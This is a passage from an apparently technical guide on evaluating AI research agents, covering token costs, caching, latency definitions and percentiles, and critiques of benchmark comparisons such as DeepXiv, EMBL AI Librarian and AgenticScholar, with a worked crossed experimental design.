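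With the older models, the tool-calling agent made more than twice as many model calls as the other two but cost about an eighth as much. Short separate calls avoid the squared term in the formula. If 40 scoring calls each read 500 tokens, they read 20,000 in total. If the model scored the same papers one after another in a single conversation, with each paper adding 500 tokens, it would read 410,000.

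The cost gap may have been smaller than eightfold. Kim and colleagues used list prices and included the caching discount for Claude Fable 5.1, but apparently not for GPT-4.1 and o3. Agents with a growing context benefit most from caching, so leaving out the discount makes them look more expensive relative to the tool-calling agent.

With Claude Fable 5.1, the advantage disappeared. All three agents cost over a dollar per question. The tool-calling agent cost 28 times as much as it had with GPT-4.1, while the other two cost three to four times as much. The tool-calling agent ran more than twice as many searches and had more papers to score. Caching could save little on the scoring calls, because each contains a different abstract and the text they share is short. Hidden reasoning may also have added to the cost. The scoring prompt specifies a single whole number from 0 to 10, but Claude Fable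 5.1 ran with its default thinking setting, and anything it wrote before the number would count as output. Kim and colleagues don't break the cost down by type of token, so the size of each effect is unknown.

The six runs together cost about $4,150, and Claude Fable 5.1 accounted for 83% of that. Repeating them several times to measure how much the results vary would be a serious expense for a university group.

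### Failed and unusual runs

Repeated runs would be useful because the cost of a run is hard to predict. According to *TokenCast* (2026), the same agent can use over ten times as many tokens in one run as in another on the same task. The formula helps explain this variation, since an increase from 20 calls to 60 raises the 20-call agent's input from 990,000 to 8.97 million tokens. A few runs like that can dominate the average on a small test, so an evaluator should also report the median and the total.

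Failed runs can distort the average in the other direction. In *Agentic Repository Mining*, some prompts for the simpler, non-agent systems were too long for the model's context window and caused an error. The token and cost averages exclude these cases, which removes the longest prompts and makes the systems look cheaper. A fairer measure is

cost per usable answer = total spending on all runs / number of usable answers.

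If 90 of 100 runs finish and cost $0.37 each, and the other ten fail and cost $1.15 each, including the failed runs raises the cost per usable answer from $0.37 to about $0.50.

Runs that fail early lower an agent's average cost without making it more efficient. In Kim and colleagues' tests, Claude Fable 5.1's safety filters declined at least one call on 95 of the 894 questions for the deep research agent, 47 for the tool-calling agent and 33 for the grep agent. A refusal during the search ended the search, so some of these runs probably cost less than full ones.

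### Report length and tokenizers

Some evaluations use "token count" for the length of the finished report. The benchmark *ADRA-Bank* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025), originally called Dr.Mi-Bench, lists three costs for research agents: time, price and report length in tokens. Reports from Gemini's agent were about 13,000 tokens long, and those from OpenAI's were about twice that. Length matters to the reader, but the report is only a small part of the tokens an agent uses. A 13,000-token report would be about 4% of Google's token estimate for a typical run of its current standard agent.

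Length doesn't reliably show which agent used more, either. The table gives averages per question from FrontierFinance, where output includes reasoning and tool calls.

| Model | Tokens in the answer | All output tokens | Answer as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1,753 | 14,119 | 12% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 1,930 | 12,545 | 15% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 1,946 | 24,820 | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 859 | 3,276 | 26% |

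GPT 5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote answers of almost the same length, but Gemini generated twice as many output tokens. Zhang and colleagues think most of the tokens outside the answer are reasoning, because tool calls are short. More reasoning can still lower the total cost if it leads to fewer steps. When the team raised Kimi K3's reasoning effort from "high" to "max", its tool calls fell from 26.7 to 19.6 per question and its cost fell too.

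Token counts from different models aren't in the same unit. Each model family has its own tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, so a chemical name that is one token for one model may be four for another. Suppose a paper is 10,000 tokens long for model A, which charges $2.00 per million tokens, and 12,500 for model B, which charges $1.80. Reading it costs 2.00 cents with A and 2.25 cents with B, even though B charges less per token.

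An evaluator can compare how much text different systems load by counting it all with one tokenizer. Park and colleagues did this for the instructions and tool descriptions that coding agents send with every call. Claude Code's came to 12,800 tokens, while those of a bare agent with a single tool came to about 240. Over 20 calls, the difference adds up to roughly 250,000 input tokens, not counting anything the agents read. This method doesn't work for hidden reasoning, because the evaluator has the provider's count but not the text. Comparing costs in dollars avoids this problem, because each provider applies its own price to its own tokens.

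## Measuring time

Evaluators use "latency" for several measurements. Suppose a user sends an agent a question. A progress note appears after 4 seconds, the first words of the answer after 170 seconds and the last words after 200 seconds. One of the agent's searches takes 2 seconds.

| Measurement | Definition | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock latency | Time from sending the question to receiving the full answer | 200 s |
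| Time to first output | Time from sending the question to receiving the first text | 4 s, or 170 s if only the answer counts |
| Service latency | Time for one call to a tool | 2 s for the search |
| Throughput | Answers or calls completed per unit of time | 3 answers a minute, if ten such runs proceed at once |

Time to first output depends on whether reasoning tokens count as output. Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* distinguishes the time to the first token, which may belong to the model's reasoning, from the time to the first token of the answer.

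"End-to-end" time is ambiguous too. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares model providers, adds up the time of all model requests in a session but excludes the time tools take between them. If searches took half of the 200 seconds, the company would report 100 seconds. That is reasonable for comparing providers, which don't control the tools, but the user still waits 200 seconds. In *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving*, a draft submitted to an Internet standards body, Gaikwad (2026) asks testers to state whether they timed the model alone, the model behind its public interface, or the whole agent with its tools.

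A simple formula links throughput and latency:

average number of runs in progress = throughput × average latency.

A service can therefore double its throughput by handling twice as many requests at once, without making any single answer faster.

### The longest chain of steps

If an agent runs its steps one at a time, its latency is the sum of their durations. When some calls run in parallel, latency is the total duration of the slowest chain of steps in which each has to wait for the one before.

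Suppose an agent plans for 5 seconds and then starts three branches at once. The first is a single search that takes 25 seconds. The second is a 10-second search followed by a 6-second read. In the third, a 4-second search leads to an 8-second read and a 9-second summary. The agent needs all three results before it spends 20 seconds writing the answer. The steps add up to 87 seconds, but the latency is

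5 + max(25, 16, 21) + 20 = 50 seconds.

If a faster search engine cuts the first branch from 25 seconds to 5, the third branch becomes the longest, so latency falls only to 46 seconds.

Parallel tool calls also don't cut time in proportion to their number. In *W&D* (2026), an agent that made one tool call per turn averaged 1,522.6 seconds per question and reached 66% accuracy on BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-find facts on the web. With three calls per turn, it averaged 904.2 seconds and reached 68%. Time fell by 41% rather than two thirds, probably because the model still had to reason between turns and each batch lasted as long as its slowest call.

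An agent can also use parallel calls to search more widely in about the same time. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) compares a single line of search with an agent that follows several hypotheses at once when the evidence is unclear. The second agent made 139.2 tool calls per question instead of 42.1, but its latency rose only from 238 to 294 seconds, and its accuracy rose from 58.3% to 66.7%. (More searching doesn't always help: in the tests by Kim and colleagues, agents that called a search tool repeatedly found fewer of the right papers than the tool did by itself.)

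An evaluator can calculate latency from the longest chain of dependent steps instead of timing the run. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a study of teams of agents, does this because queues on a shared computer cluster vary from run to run. Each agent has its own clock, which moves forward as the agent works. When an agent receives a message, its clock jumps to the sender's time if that is later. The latest time on any clock at the end is the task's latency. This makes comparisons between designs fair, but it leaves out the time a real user would spend waiting in queues.

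### Why the same run can take longer

Studies disagree about whether the model's reasoning or its tools take more time. *DualSpec* (2026) finds that reasoning takes most of the time. *When Planning Fails Despite Correct Execution* (2026) reports about 80 seconds for a Google search step and 3 seconds for a model call. In that system, doubling the model's speed would shorten the combined 83 seconds by less than 2%. The 80 seconds include opening and browsing the pages found, so the studies may disagree partly because they define a search differently.

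When the provider is busy, a request may wait in a queue before the model starts on it. Under heavy load, this wait can account for most of the time to first token, according to Gaikwad. The evaluator's own concurrent runs add to the load. If the evaluator fixes the number of concurrent runs, a new run starts only when another finishes, so a slow system receives fewer requests, whereas with a fixed arrival rate, requests keep coming and the queue can grow.

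Rate limits cap how many requests a provider accepts in a given period, and an agent that exceeds the cap must wait and retry. A failed request can cause an even longer delay. If a search normally takes 2 seconds but the first attempt hangs until a 30-second timeout, the agent gets its results after 32 seconds.

Caching may make a second run of the same question faster, because the search service has kept the results and the model provider has kept its processing of the prompt. Distance from the server adds time to every call. Artificial Analysis sends its tests from one Google data-centre region in the central United States and acknowledges that this may favour some providers.

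Higher reasoning effort usually adds time because a model generates its tokens in sequence. At 20 tokens a second, 6,000 extra reasoning tokens take five minutes. The extra reasoning can make up for the added time if it leads to fewer searches. In FrontierFinance, fewer searches offset the cost of Kimi K3's extra reasoning.

### Medians and slow runs

Suppose 90 of 100 runs take 100 seconds and the other ten take 1,000. The mean is 190 seconds, although no run took close to that time. The median, 100 seconds, describes a typical run. The 95th percentile, the time within which at least 95% of runs finish, is 1,000 seconds and shows how long an unlucky user waits. The mean is still useful for planning total running time. Running all 100 questions one after another would take 19,000 seconds, or over five hours.

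Slow runs matter more when a system must wait for several at once. *Explore Before Committing* also times a method that runs five independent searches and takes a vote, so it takes as long as the slowest search. If each search has a 10% chance of being slow, the chance that at least one is slow is 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

Estimating high latency percentiles requires many runs. Gaikwad recommends at least 1,000 samples for the 99th percentile, which leaves ten observations above it. By the same standard, a benchmark with 100 questions is large enough to estimate the 90th percentile but not the 99th.

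A time limit can make the mean run time uninformative. In *Experiments in Agentic AI for Science* (2026), every run of a deep-research agent hit a 600-second limit, so the mean is exactly 600 seconds and the time the agent would have needed is unknown. If fewer than half the runs had hit the limit, the median would still have been correct.

### DeepXiv's service test

Qian and colleagues timed their paper service, DeepXiv, on 1,000 papers with 16 calls running at once. They called it from the same region and from another country. From each location, they compared a cold cache, where the service has to fetch the item from storage, with a warm one, where it has a recent copy ready. The table shows the mean time per call in milliseconds.

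| Request | Near, cold | Near, warm | Far, cold | Far, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Header | 23 | 13 | 143 | 115 |
| Brief metadata | 188 | 164 | 307 | 196 |
| First 10,000 characters | 102 | 30 | 201 | 112 |
| Full text | 108 | 146 | 216 | 168 |
| Full text in structured form | 204 | 132 | 283 | 182 |

All of these times are short compared with a model call that takes several seconds, but some are odd. From nearby, the full text took longer with a warm cache than with a cold one, and brief metadata took longer than the full text. Distance added between 22 and 120 milliseconds, though it should delay every call by a similar amount. A few very slow calls could explain these results. For example, the warm full-text calls were 38 milliseconds slower on average, and ten calls out of 1,000 delayed by 3.8 seconds each would produce that difference. Qian and colleagues report only means, so readers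 can't check this.

They also report that the service is 54.6 times as fast as the conventional workflow of downloading papers and converting them to plain text. Downloading the same 1,000 papers took 31 minutes and 12 seconds, and converting them on eight A100 GPUs took 88 minutes and 49 seconds, for a total of 7.2 seconds per paper. The service took a mean of 132 milliseconds to return structured text to a nearby caller with a warm cache, which gives the ratio of 54.6. With a distant caller and a cold cache, the ratio is 25.

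The 132 milliseconds in this ratio are the latency of one call, but the 7.2 seconds are the elapsed time of a batch divided by its size, which is the inverse of throughput. With 16 calls always in progress, the service would complete 16 / 0.132 ≈ 121 calls a second and deliver all 1,000 papers in about 8.2 seconds, roughly 870 times as fast as the conventional workflow. The speed-up for a single paper is unknown because Qian and colleagues didn't time the conventional workflow on one paper alone.

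The ratio also excludes the preparation that makes the service fast. Qian and colleagues had already spent about 72 hours on 64 H100 chips converting their whole collection, and another 100 hours adding summaries and other material. In total, this took about 11,000 chip-hours for 2.95 million papers, or 13 chip-seconds per paper. The conventional workflow used 43 chip-seconds per paper, but processed only the papers that were requested. At these rates, preparing the whole collection saves computing time only after agents have opened about 930,000 different papers.

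The conventional workflow may also have been unusually slow. Qian and colleagues' bulk conversion used under 6 chip-seconds per paper, about an eighth of what the conventional workflow used, and newer chips probably explain only part of the difference. Their result supports the narrower conclusion that an agent that reads prepared text avoids downloading and converting papers while the user waits. How much this shortens a whole run depends on what else the agent does, which they measured separately in their question-answering test.

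### Five guidelines per system

*MedProbeBench* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) had 17 systems write clinical guidelines for 50 types of tumour. It measured wall-clock latency on five of the 50 tasks for each system timed. The last column of the table shows output tokens divided by time.

| System | Type | Mean time | Output tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Model with search | 39 s | 3,331 | 85 |
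| GPT-5 | Model with search | 114 s | 10,661 | 94 |
| GPT-5.2 | Model with search | 109 s | 4,964 | 46 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | Research agent | 116 s | 12,559 | 108 |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | Research agent | 192 s | 17,227 | 90 |
| o4-mini Deep Research | Research agent | 362 s | 15,300 | 42 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that commercial research agents are much slower than models with search. Much of the difference may come from output length. Perplexity's agent took 68% longer than GPT-5 but also produced 62% more tokens. The open-source Tongyi agent took about as long as GPT-5. OpenAI's o4-mini agent is the exception, since it ran for a long time and produced tokens slowly.

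With only five tasks, small differences in average time don't mean much. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 54 seconds in its standard mode and 41 seconds in its thinking mode, though extra reasoning should take longer. A single standard run that took 65 seconds too long would account for the whole gap. Liu and colleagues also estimate that a research agent would take 5 to 8 hours to complete 50 tasks, but at the averages they measured, the two commercial agents would need 2.7 and 5 hours if they ran one task at a time.

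Timings are missing for four of the seven research agents, including both versions of MiroThinker, which had the highest quality scores. The study therefore can't show how much extra time its best results required. Liu and colleagues also estimated token counts where a product didn't provide them, but their table doesn't mark which counts are estimates. The table lists only 700 input tokens for the o4-mini agent, which can't include the web pages the agent read.

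### Waiting for search in DR Tulu 2

Search delays add up when a developer trains an agent, because the agent has to attempt thousands of questions. *DR Tulu 2* (Chen, Faria and colleagues, released in December 2026) compares training on the live web with training on a local index of pages collected in advance. In each attempt, the agent spent an average of 186 seconds waiting for searches on the live web and 0.8 seconds with the local index.

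The waits are 233 times shorter, but whole attempts speed up by much less. If the model needed 300 seconds for its own work, an attempt would go from 486 to about 301 seconds, making it 1.6 times faster. As with DeepXiv, the comparison excludes the time spent collecting the pages. People who use the finished agent on the live web don't get this speedup, because they still have to wait for live searches.

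For training, throughput matters more than how long one attempt takes. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* reports that a typical attempt makes more than 100 searches, and it models a limit of 300 search requests per second. At 100 searches each, at most three attempts could finish per second, however many chips the developer added, unless the searches ran on a local index, which removes the limit.

Hardware differences can distort time comparisons. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes an agent that needed 750 chip-hours of reinforcement learning, compared with 9,700 for the original DR Tulu. DR Tulu made 6.8 times as many attempts and used about 1.9 times as much chip time on each. The paper attributes the difference in time per attempt to local search and different chips, rather than to its training method.

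### What a latency report must state

Another evaluator can repeat a latency test only if the report includes:

- where the clock starts and stops, and whether it includes queues, tools and grading. In *Taming Scylla* (2026), three LLM judges took 77 to 86% of the total time on a simple coding task, so counting them would make the agent look four to seven times slower;
- the date, the exact product or backbone model, its reasoning effort and the length of its answers;
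- the provider, the region the requests came from, and the hardware if the evaluator ran the model;
- how many runs were in progress at once, and whether the evaluator fixed that number or the rate at which new runs started;
- whether caches were cold or warm, with the time spent preparing the corpus given separately;
- the rules for timeouts, rate limits, retries and failed runs. *DailyReport* (2026) allowed research agents 1,800 seconds, so it would record a 900-second run in full, while a 600-second limit would cut it off;
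- the number of questions, the number of runs per question, the median and a high percentile, preferably with the time of every run.

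## Testing an agent against a search-and-read pipeline

An agent that reads papers in stages loads less text than a pipeline that opens every search result in full. Showing that the agent also answers better is harder, and showing which part of it is responsible is harder still, because the two systems usually use different search engines, search different collections and receive the text in different forms.

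### DeepXiv's 47 questions

Qian and colleagues made this comparison with DeepXiv, their interface to nearly three million preprints. They put together 47 questions that require collecting and checking evidence from papers, such as the question about the best benchmark score of the last month. The baseline search-and-read pipeline used Google Search and Jina Reader, and the other version used DeepXiv's filters and staged reading.

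Qian and colleagues report that DeepXiv gave consistently better answers with several models and substantially reduced tokens and running time. They show the sizes of these differences only in a chart. The text doesn't describe how they graded the answers, so readers can't tell whether a person or a language model did the grading, or whether the grader knew which system had written each answer.

The token result is the most credible of the three because it doesn't depend on grading and follows from the size of the pieces the agent reads. skills.sh's *deepxiv cli*, a guide to the service's command-line tool, estimates 500 to 1,000 tokens for a search and about 500 for a brief summary of a paper. One search, five summaries and the 1,661-token introduction of the example paper would come to about 5,200 tokens, less than a quarter of that paper's full text. The saving shrinks if the agent needs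 to read more.

The quality result is weaker, partly because the test has only 47 questions. Suppose the two systems did equally well on 37 of them and differed on ten. If DeepXiv won eight of the ten, equally good systems would still produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time. If it won nine, giving it an overall lead of 17 percentage points, that probability would fall to about 2%. Repeating the test with other models helps less than it seems to, because any peculiarity of the questions affects every model.

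Even a large lead would not show why DeepXiv did better, because several things changed at once.

| What changed | Baseline | DeepXiv |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | The open web | 2.95 million preprints |
| Search | Google's ranking | Keyword and embedding search, with filters |
| Conversion to plain text | During the run | In advance |
| Reading | Full text | Header, section, then full text |

The date filter probably matters a lot on these questions. It removes every older paper in one step, while the baseline may have to open several pages to learn that they are too old. The same guide shows the filter as two settings in the search command, a start date and an end date. Google also lets users restrict results by date, but Qian and colleagues don't report whether the baseline did so. If it didn't, part of DeepXiv's lead could come from a setting the baseline could also have used.

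The filter would help much less on a question that isn't limited to a time period, such as how researchers evaluate diversity in recommendation systems. DeepXiv could even be at a disadvantage, because its embedding search covers titles, abstracts and section summaries instead of full texts. It may therefore miss a paper whose relevant passage is deep in the methods section. It also can't find a journal article that never appeared as a preprint.

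The same tools can score poorly on harder questions. *AutoResearchBench* (Xiong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gave agents DeepXiv's search tool and 600 descriptions, each of a paper to identify. For a tenth of the descriptions, no matching paper existed, and the agent had to recognise this. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was right 9.39% of the time. The question writers had removed obvious keywords and built the descriptions from minor details in the full text, so the score does not estimate how well DeepXiv handles ordinary requests. The results also come from models of early 2026.

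The test also doesn't measure the value of letting a model choose its own steps, because Qian and colleagues describe both versions as agent pipelines. To measure that, an evaluator would have to compare an agent with a fixed script that has the same search and reading tools.

### Charging for preparation

DeepXiv's cost per question leaves out the roughly 11,000 chip-hours that went into preparing the papers. If a chip cost $2 an hour, preparing the whole collection would cost about $22,000.

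Dividing that sum by the 47 test questions would add $468 to each, which greatly overstates the cost per question because other people also use this public service. Leaving the sum out would treat the preparation as free. At a saving of five cents per question, DeepXiv would recover the cost after 440,000 questions.

Dividing the computation used for preparation among many questions is fair if the service receives that many before the preparation has to be redone. A university group that builds an index for a single literature review should count all of the computation toward that review. New papers also have to be processed as they appear. At the original rate of 13 chip-seconds each, a thousand papers a day would take about 3.6 chip-hours, though DeepXiv now uses the web version of a new preprint where one exists, which should take less computation to convert than a PDF.

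The baseline also has a preparation cost, because Google had to collect and index the web. A commercial search fee can recover some of that cost, but DeepXiv is free to registered users, so they pay nothing towards its preparation. Comparing only what users pay would therefore favour DeepXiv even if the two services cost the same to run.

Which costs to include also depends on the comparison. Plain text helps both an agent that reads whole papers and one that reads in stages, but the summaries mainly help the one that reads in stages. To test whether staged reading is worth its cost, an evaluator should therefore count the cost of the summaries (about 6,400 chip-hours, or $12,800 at the same price) against it and split the cost of conversion between the two agents.

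### Changing the source of evidence

Another approach is to keep the agent and replace only its search tool. *EMBL AI Librarian* does this with Librarian, a search layer built on Europe PMC. Librarian uses a model, GLM-5, to turn a plain-language question into up to seven keyword searches, each of which can return up to 50 papers. The software splits the available full texts into paragraphs and uses keyword matching to select up to 16 per paper, including the abstract. GLM-5 then picks out the relevant sentences, and the agent receives these with their sources instead of whole papers.

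The paper's main result is a gain of more than 16 points in citation F1 over earlier systems on ScholarQABench. The table shows where the gain comes from. The version of OpenScholar in the table uses a 70-billion-parameter model.

| System | Search | Biomedicine | Neuroscience |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenScholar-70B | OpenScholar's, on its own collection | 55.9 | 63.1 |
| New agent with GLM-5 | Keyword search on the same collection | 67.0 | 68.5 |
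| New agent with GLM-5 | Librarian on Europe PMC | 73.8 | 79.4 |

Averaged over the two subjects, citation F1 rose by about 17 points from the top row to the bottom one. Roughly half of the increase came before Librarian, when the team switched to a new agent with a model about ten times as large, and the other half came with Librarian. With 1,451 questions in biomedicine and 1,308 in neuroscience, chance is unlikely to explain either half.

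The middle and bottom rows still differ in both collection and method. The middle version neither plans several searches nor filters the results, as the paper's appendix points out. Running Librarian's planning and filtering on OpenScholar's collection would have shown how much of the gain came from the method and how much from Europe PMC.

The claim-verification test is more informative because it tests two agents with two sources of evidence. Both agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The simple agent reads the evidence once and gives a verdict. ProClaim extracts facts from the evidence and searches again if it decides it doesn't have enough. The table shows how often each agent's verdict matched the experts' on the 419 claims.

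| Agent | PubMed and Semantic Scholar | Librarian | Gain from Librarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent | 51% | 66% | 15 points |
| ProClaim | 75% | 80% | 5 points |
| Gain from ProClaim | 24 points | 14 points | |

Librarian helped the simple agent three times as much as it helped ProClaim, probably because ProClaim already does some of the same work of sifting through papers for relevant evidence. A test with only one agent would have been misleading about how much Librarian helps. The five-point gain for ProClaim is also uncertain, because each figure has a margin of error of about four points.

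The team had to alter ProClaim slightly to connect it to Librarian. ProClaim normally reads full papers and extracts facts from them, but with Librarian it only labelled the sentences it received. The team also removed information that Librarian doesn't supply, such as citation counts, from the step that decides whether the evidence is sufficient. The source is therefore the main difference between the two setups, but not the only one.

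In the direct comparison with web search, on open-form LitQA2, Librarian led by 78.9% to 70.3%. That lead may depend on the choice of questions. The team kept only the 91 of the 199 public questions whose source paper Librarian could fetch as full text. Europe PMC listed full text for the source papers of another 50, but the software couldn't retrieve them in the format it needs.

A user with a question doesn't know in advance whether Europe PMC holds the answer. If GPT-5.4 with Librarian did only as well on the other 108 questions as it did from memory (17.6%), its accuracy on all 199 would be about 46%. Web search would then score higher overall if it answered more than a quarter of those 108 correctly. This assumption may be too harsh on Librarian, which can also draw on abstracts and related papers. Some of the missing papers may also be behind paywalls that block web search too. The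 result shows that Librarian is good at finding evidence in papers it can reach, but not that a biologist should replace web search with it.

Before Librarian planned its searches, the software also gave it a test-specific hint that the answer was often a short value, a gene or a mutation, and that Librarian should keep every name in the question. The paper describes no such hint for web search.

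*EMBL AI Librarian* reports no token counts or running times, even though it presents the cost of reading full papers as a reason to build the system. Token use can be roughly estimated from the system's settings. For a written summary, the agent receives up to 60 pieces of evidence of about 250 words each, or some 20,000 tokens in total. GLM-5 may have to read much more to select them. Seven searches returning 50 papers each, at the software's limit of 3,072 tokens of text per paper, give an upper limit of about 1.1 million tokens. The real figure is probably far lower, because searches overlap and many papers have no full text. Even so, counting only the tokens the agent receives would leave out most of the text the system reads.

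### One model for every system

The tests of AgenticScholar show how hard it can be to compare systems that run on different models. *AgenticScholar* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that organises a collection of papers before anyone asks a question. Language models extract the problem, the method, the datasets and other details from each paper, and the system stores these in a knowledge graph, a network of linked entries in which related problems and methods form a hierarchy. When a question arrives, AgenticScholar matches it to a ready-made plan or writes a new one, then follows the plan through the graph.

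Lan and colleagues ran one task, suggesting new research ideas, with eight backbone models and changed nothing else. The cost ranged from $0.026 with the cheapest version of Grok 4.1 Fast to $1.737 with Claude Opus 4.5, a 67-fold difference. Time ranged from 147 to 674 seconds. Scores for novelty, feasibility and impact, on a scale of 1 to 10, varied by only about one point. If two systems use different models, the choice of model could therefore affect cost more than any improvement in searching or reading.

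In their main comparison, Lan and colleagues ran AgenticScholar and two open-source research agents, Open Deep Researcher and SmolAgent, on GPT-5. They couldn't do this with the closed products they tested, which included Elicit and Gemini Deep Research. The table compares AgenticScholar with Open Deep Researcher. Its times are calculated from the percentages that Lan and colleagues report relative to Elicit.

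| Task | Open Deep Researcher, time | AgenticScholar, time | AgenticScholar, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trends in research problems | 362 s | 388 s | 17,935 |
| Trends in methods | 375 s | 369 s | 11,649 |
| New research ideas | 333 s | 379 s | 73,519 |
| Most important papers | 316 s | 0.9 s | 372 |

Lan and colleagues also divide the tokens by stage. For planning and retrieval, AgenticScholar used an average of 355 tokens per question, compared with 12,056 for SmolAgent and 237,057 for Open Deep Researcher. Nearly all of AgenticScholar's tokens went into the reasoning that followed, and on two of the tasks it took slightly longer than Open Deep Researcher. (The stages don't add up exactly to the totals, but the largest discrepancy is under 140 tokens.)

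The saving is so large because AgenticScholar looks up material that language models extracted earlier, while Open Deep Researcher has to find and read its material on the web during the run. The clearest case in the breakdown is choosing the most important papers, where AgenticScholar used no reasoning tokens and took less than a second. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that building the graph takes a lot of computation, but the token comparison doesn't include it.

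The larger the collection, the more questions it takes for the graph to save as many tokens as were used to build it. If extraction takes 50,000 tokens per paper, a graph of 200 papers would take 10 million tokens to build. If each question then saves 236,702 tokens, the difference between the two systems in planning and retrieval, the graph would save those 10 million tokens after 43 questions. A graph of DeepXiv's 2.95 million preprints would need about 620,000 questions.

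GPT-5 also served as the judge. If it gives its own writing higher scores, AgenticScholar and the open-source agents should benefit about equally, because they all used GPT-5. The same bias could still distort the comparison with the closed products. AgenticScholar and Open Deep Researcher differed modestly in quality. On trends in research problems, their scores work out to 7.9 and 7.3 for correctness, and 9.0 and 9.1 for relevance. The questions covered only five topics.

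The questions also suited AgenticScholar because they matched plans already in its library. The same was true of a separate test against an ordinary pipeline that retrieved eight passages per paper and answered with GPT-4.1 nano. Lan and colleagues derived that test's 197 questions, about how methods or datasets rank against each other, from AgenticScholar's own ranking plans. AgenticScholar scored 0.606 for the item in first place and the pipeline scored 0.411, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The pipeline might do better on questions that AgenticScholar's plans don't cover.

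Lan and colleagues' tests of single components are easier to interpret. They ran 266 questions about one research topic through the full system and then removed parts of it.

| Version | Input tokens | Output tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 7,700 | 900 | 9.3 s |
| Without stored results | 23,000 | 2,800 | 13.7 s |
| Without stored results or parallel steps | 22,800 | 2,800 | 23.3 s |

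Storing the results of earlier questions cut input tokens by two thirds. Running steps in parallel cut the time from 23.3 to 13.7 seconds and left token use almost unchanged. The benefit of stored results depends on how much the questions overlap, so a user who asks a single question would gain little. The table has no version with stored results but without parallel steps, so it doesn't show how much time parallel steps save once the results of many steps are already stored.

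### A crossed design

An evaluator can find out why an agent such as DeepXiv's beats a search-and-read pipeline by testing four versions that pair each of two search methods with each of two reading methods. All four use the same model, instructions, collection and budget. The table shows made-up results.

| | Whole papers | Staged reading |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain search** | 50% correct, 120,000 tokens | 46% correct, 50,000 tokens |
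| **Filtered search** | 68% correct, 110,000 tokens | 70% correct, 35,000 tokens |

Qian and colleagues changed both the search and the reading method at once, comparing only plain search and whole-paper reading against filtered search and staged reading. In this example, they would see a gain of 20 percentage points with 85,000 fewer tokens, and might credit staged reading with both.

The other two corners separate the causes. If y is a result, with P or F for plain or filtered search and W or S for whole papers or staged reading, then

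effect of search = [(y_FW − y_PW) + (y_FS − y_PS)] / 2,

effect of reading = [(y_PS − y_PW) + (y_FS − y_FW)] / 2,

interaction = (y_FS − y_FW) − (y_PS − y_PW).

Better search raises accuracy by (18 + 24) / 2 = 21 points, while staged reading changes it by (−4 + 2) / 2 = −1 point. Better search saves 12,500 tokens and staged reading saves 72,500. The whole gain in accuracy therefore comes from better search, and most of the token saving comes from staged reading. A developer with this result could add date filters to an existing pipeline and get most of the improvement in quality without preparing any summaries.

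The interaction is 2 − (−4) = 6 points, so staged reading does better when the search is good. With plain search, the agent may see many unsuitable papers and reject the right one after reading only its header. The ranking of search methods may also change with the backbone model. According to *EMBL AI Librarian*, recent studies found that a capable model that writes several keyword searches can match or beat embedding search.

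Keeping the collection the same is the hardest part, because Google searches the whole web and its results change. The evaluator could discard every Google result that isn't in the preprint collection, or replace Google with a search service over a fixed set of pages. *DeepResearchGym* (2025) offers such a service. Research systems performed about as well with it as with commercial search, and their ranking stayed the same. All four versions should also receive text from the same conversion, so that an error in a table affects them equally.

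*ScholarStack* (2026), which compares versions of a paper-search agent with and without prepared material, limits each run to four model calls, eight searches and six full-text papers. Budget limits like these stop one version from winning just because it used more resources, but they can also cut one version off more often than another.

*Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* (2026) compares five ways of searching and reading, with 540 runs of each. Average token use was similar, between 762,000 and 846,000 per question. But 71% of runs ended normally in the "raw" condition, which searched about half as often as the others, compared with 53 to 57% in the other four. Most of the runs that didn't end normally filled the context window. An evaluator should therefore report how the runs ended as well as how many were correct.

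The same study comes close to testing the effect of reading alone. The agent made about 7.5 searches per question in both the "keyword" and "read-first" conditions, but in the read-first condition the surrounding software forced it to make some of its attempts to find evidence in papers. Accuracy was identical. Only 22 of the 1,720 forced attempts (1.3%) targeted the right paper, compared with 381 of the 3,478 attempts the agent chose to make (11%). The forced attempts may have come before the search had found the right paper, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from more reading later in the run.

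The choice of questions affects the results for all four versions. About half the questions should specify a date range, so that the evaluator can measure the date filter's effect with and without one. Some answers should be in appendices, where staged reading is most likely to miss them. Including questions that the collection can't answer will show which versions report that no answer is available.

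A crossed design needs more questions than DeepXiv's test had. At an accuracy of around 60%, 47 questions would give a margin of error of about 14 points for the effect of search or reading, and 28 for the interaction. With 500 questions, the margins fall to about 4 and 9 points. These margins are calculated as if the four results were independent. They should be narrower in practice, because all four versions answer the same questions and a hard question tends to be hard for each of them. Running 500 questions three times in each of the four versions takes 6,000 runs, which at 40 cents each would cost $2,400 before grading.

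Testing whether the agent does better when it chooses its own steps would require rerunning all four versions with a fixed script in control, which doubles the number of runs. The evaluator could first rerun only the version that did best, with the script in control, and see whether its accuracy falls.

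## Comparing complete search platforms

A researcher choosing between Elicit and Google Scholar can't choose the model, search engine and collection of papers separately. Comparing complete platforms can show which one works best for a given kind of question, but usually not why. The result may depend on the papers each platform covers, the day of the test and who wrote the questions.

### One target paper, 50 queries

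Recall@k measures how many of the relevant papers a platform lists among its first k results:

Recall@k = relevant papers among the first k results / all relevant papers.

If eight papers are relevant and four are in the first ten results, Recall@10 is 0.5. When a query has only one target paper, Recall@k is 1 if the target is in the first k results and 0 otherwise, so the average over all queries is the share of targets found in the first k results. Suppose that, out of five queries, four have their targets at positions 1, 3, 12 and 1, and the fifth target doesn't appear. Recall@1 is then 2/5 = 0.4 and Recall@10 is 3/5 = 0.6. Recall@1 matters for an agent that opens only the top result, while Recall@10 matters more for a person skimming a page of results.

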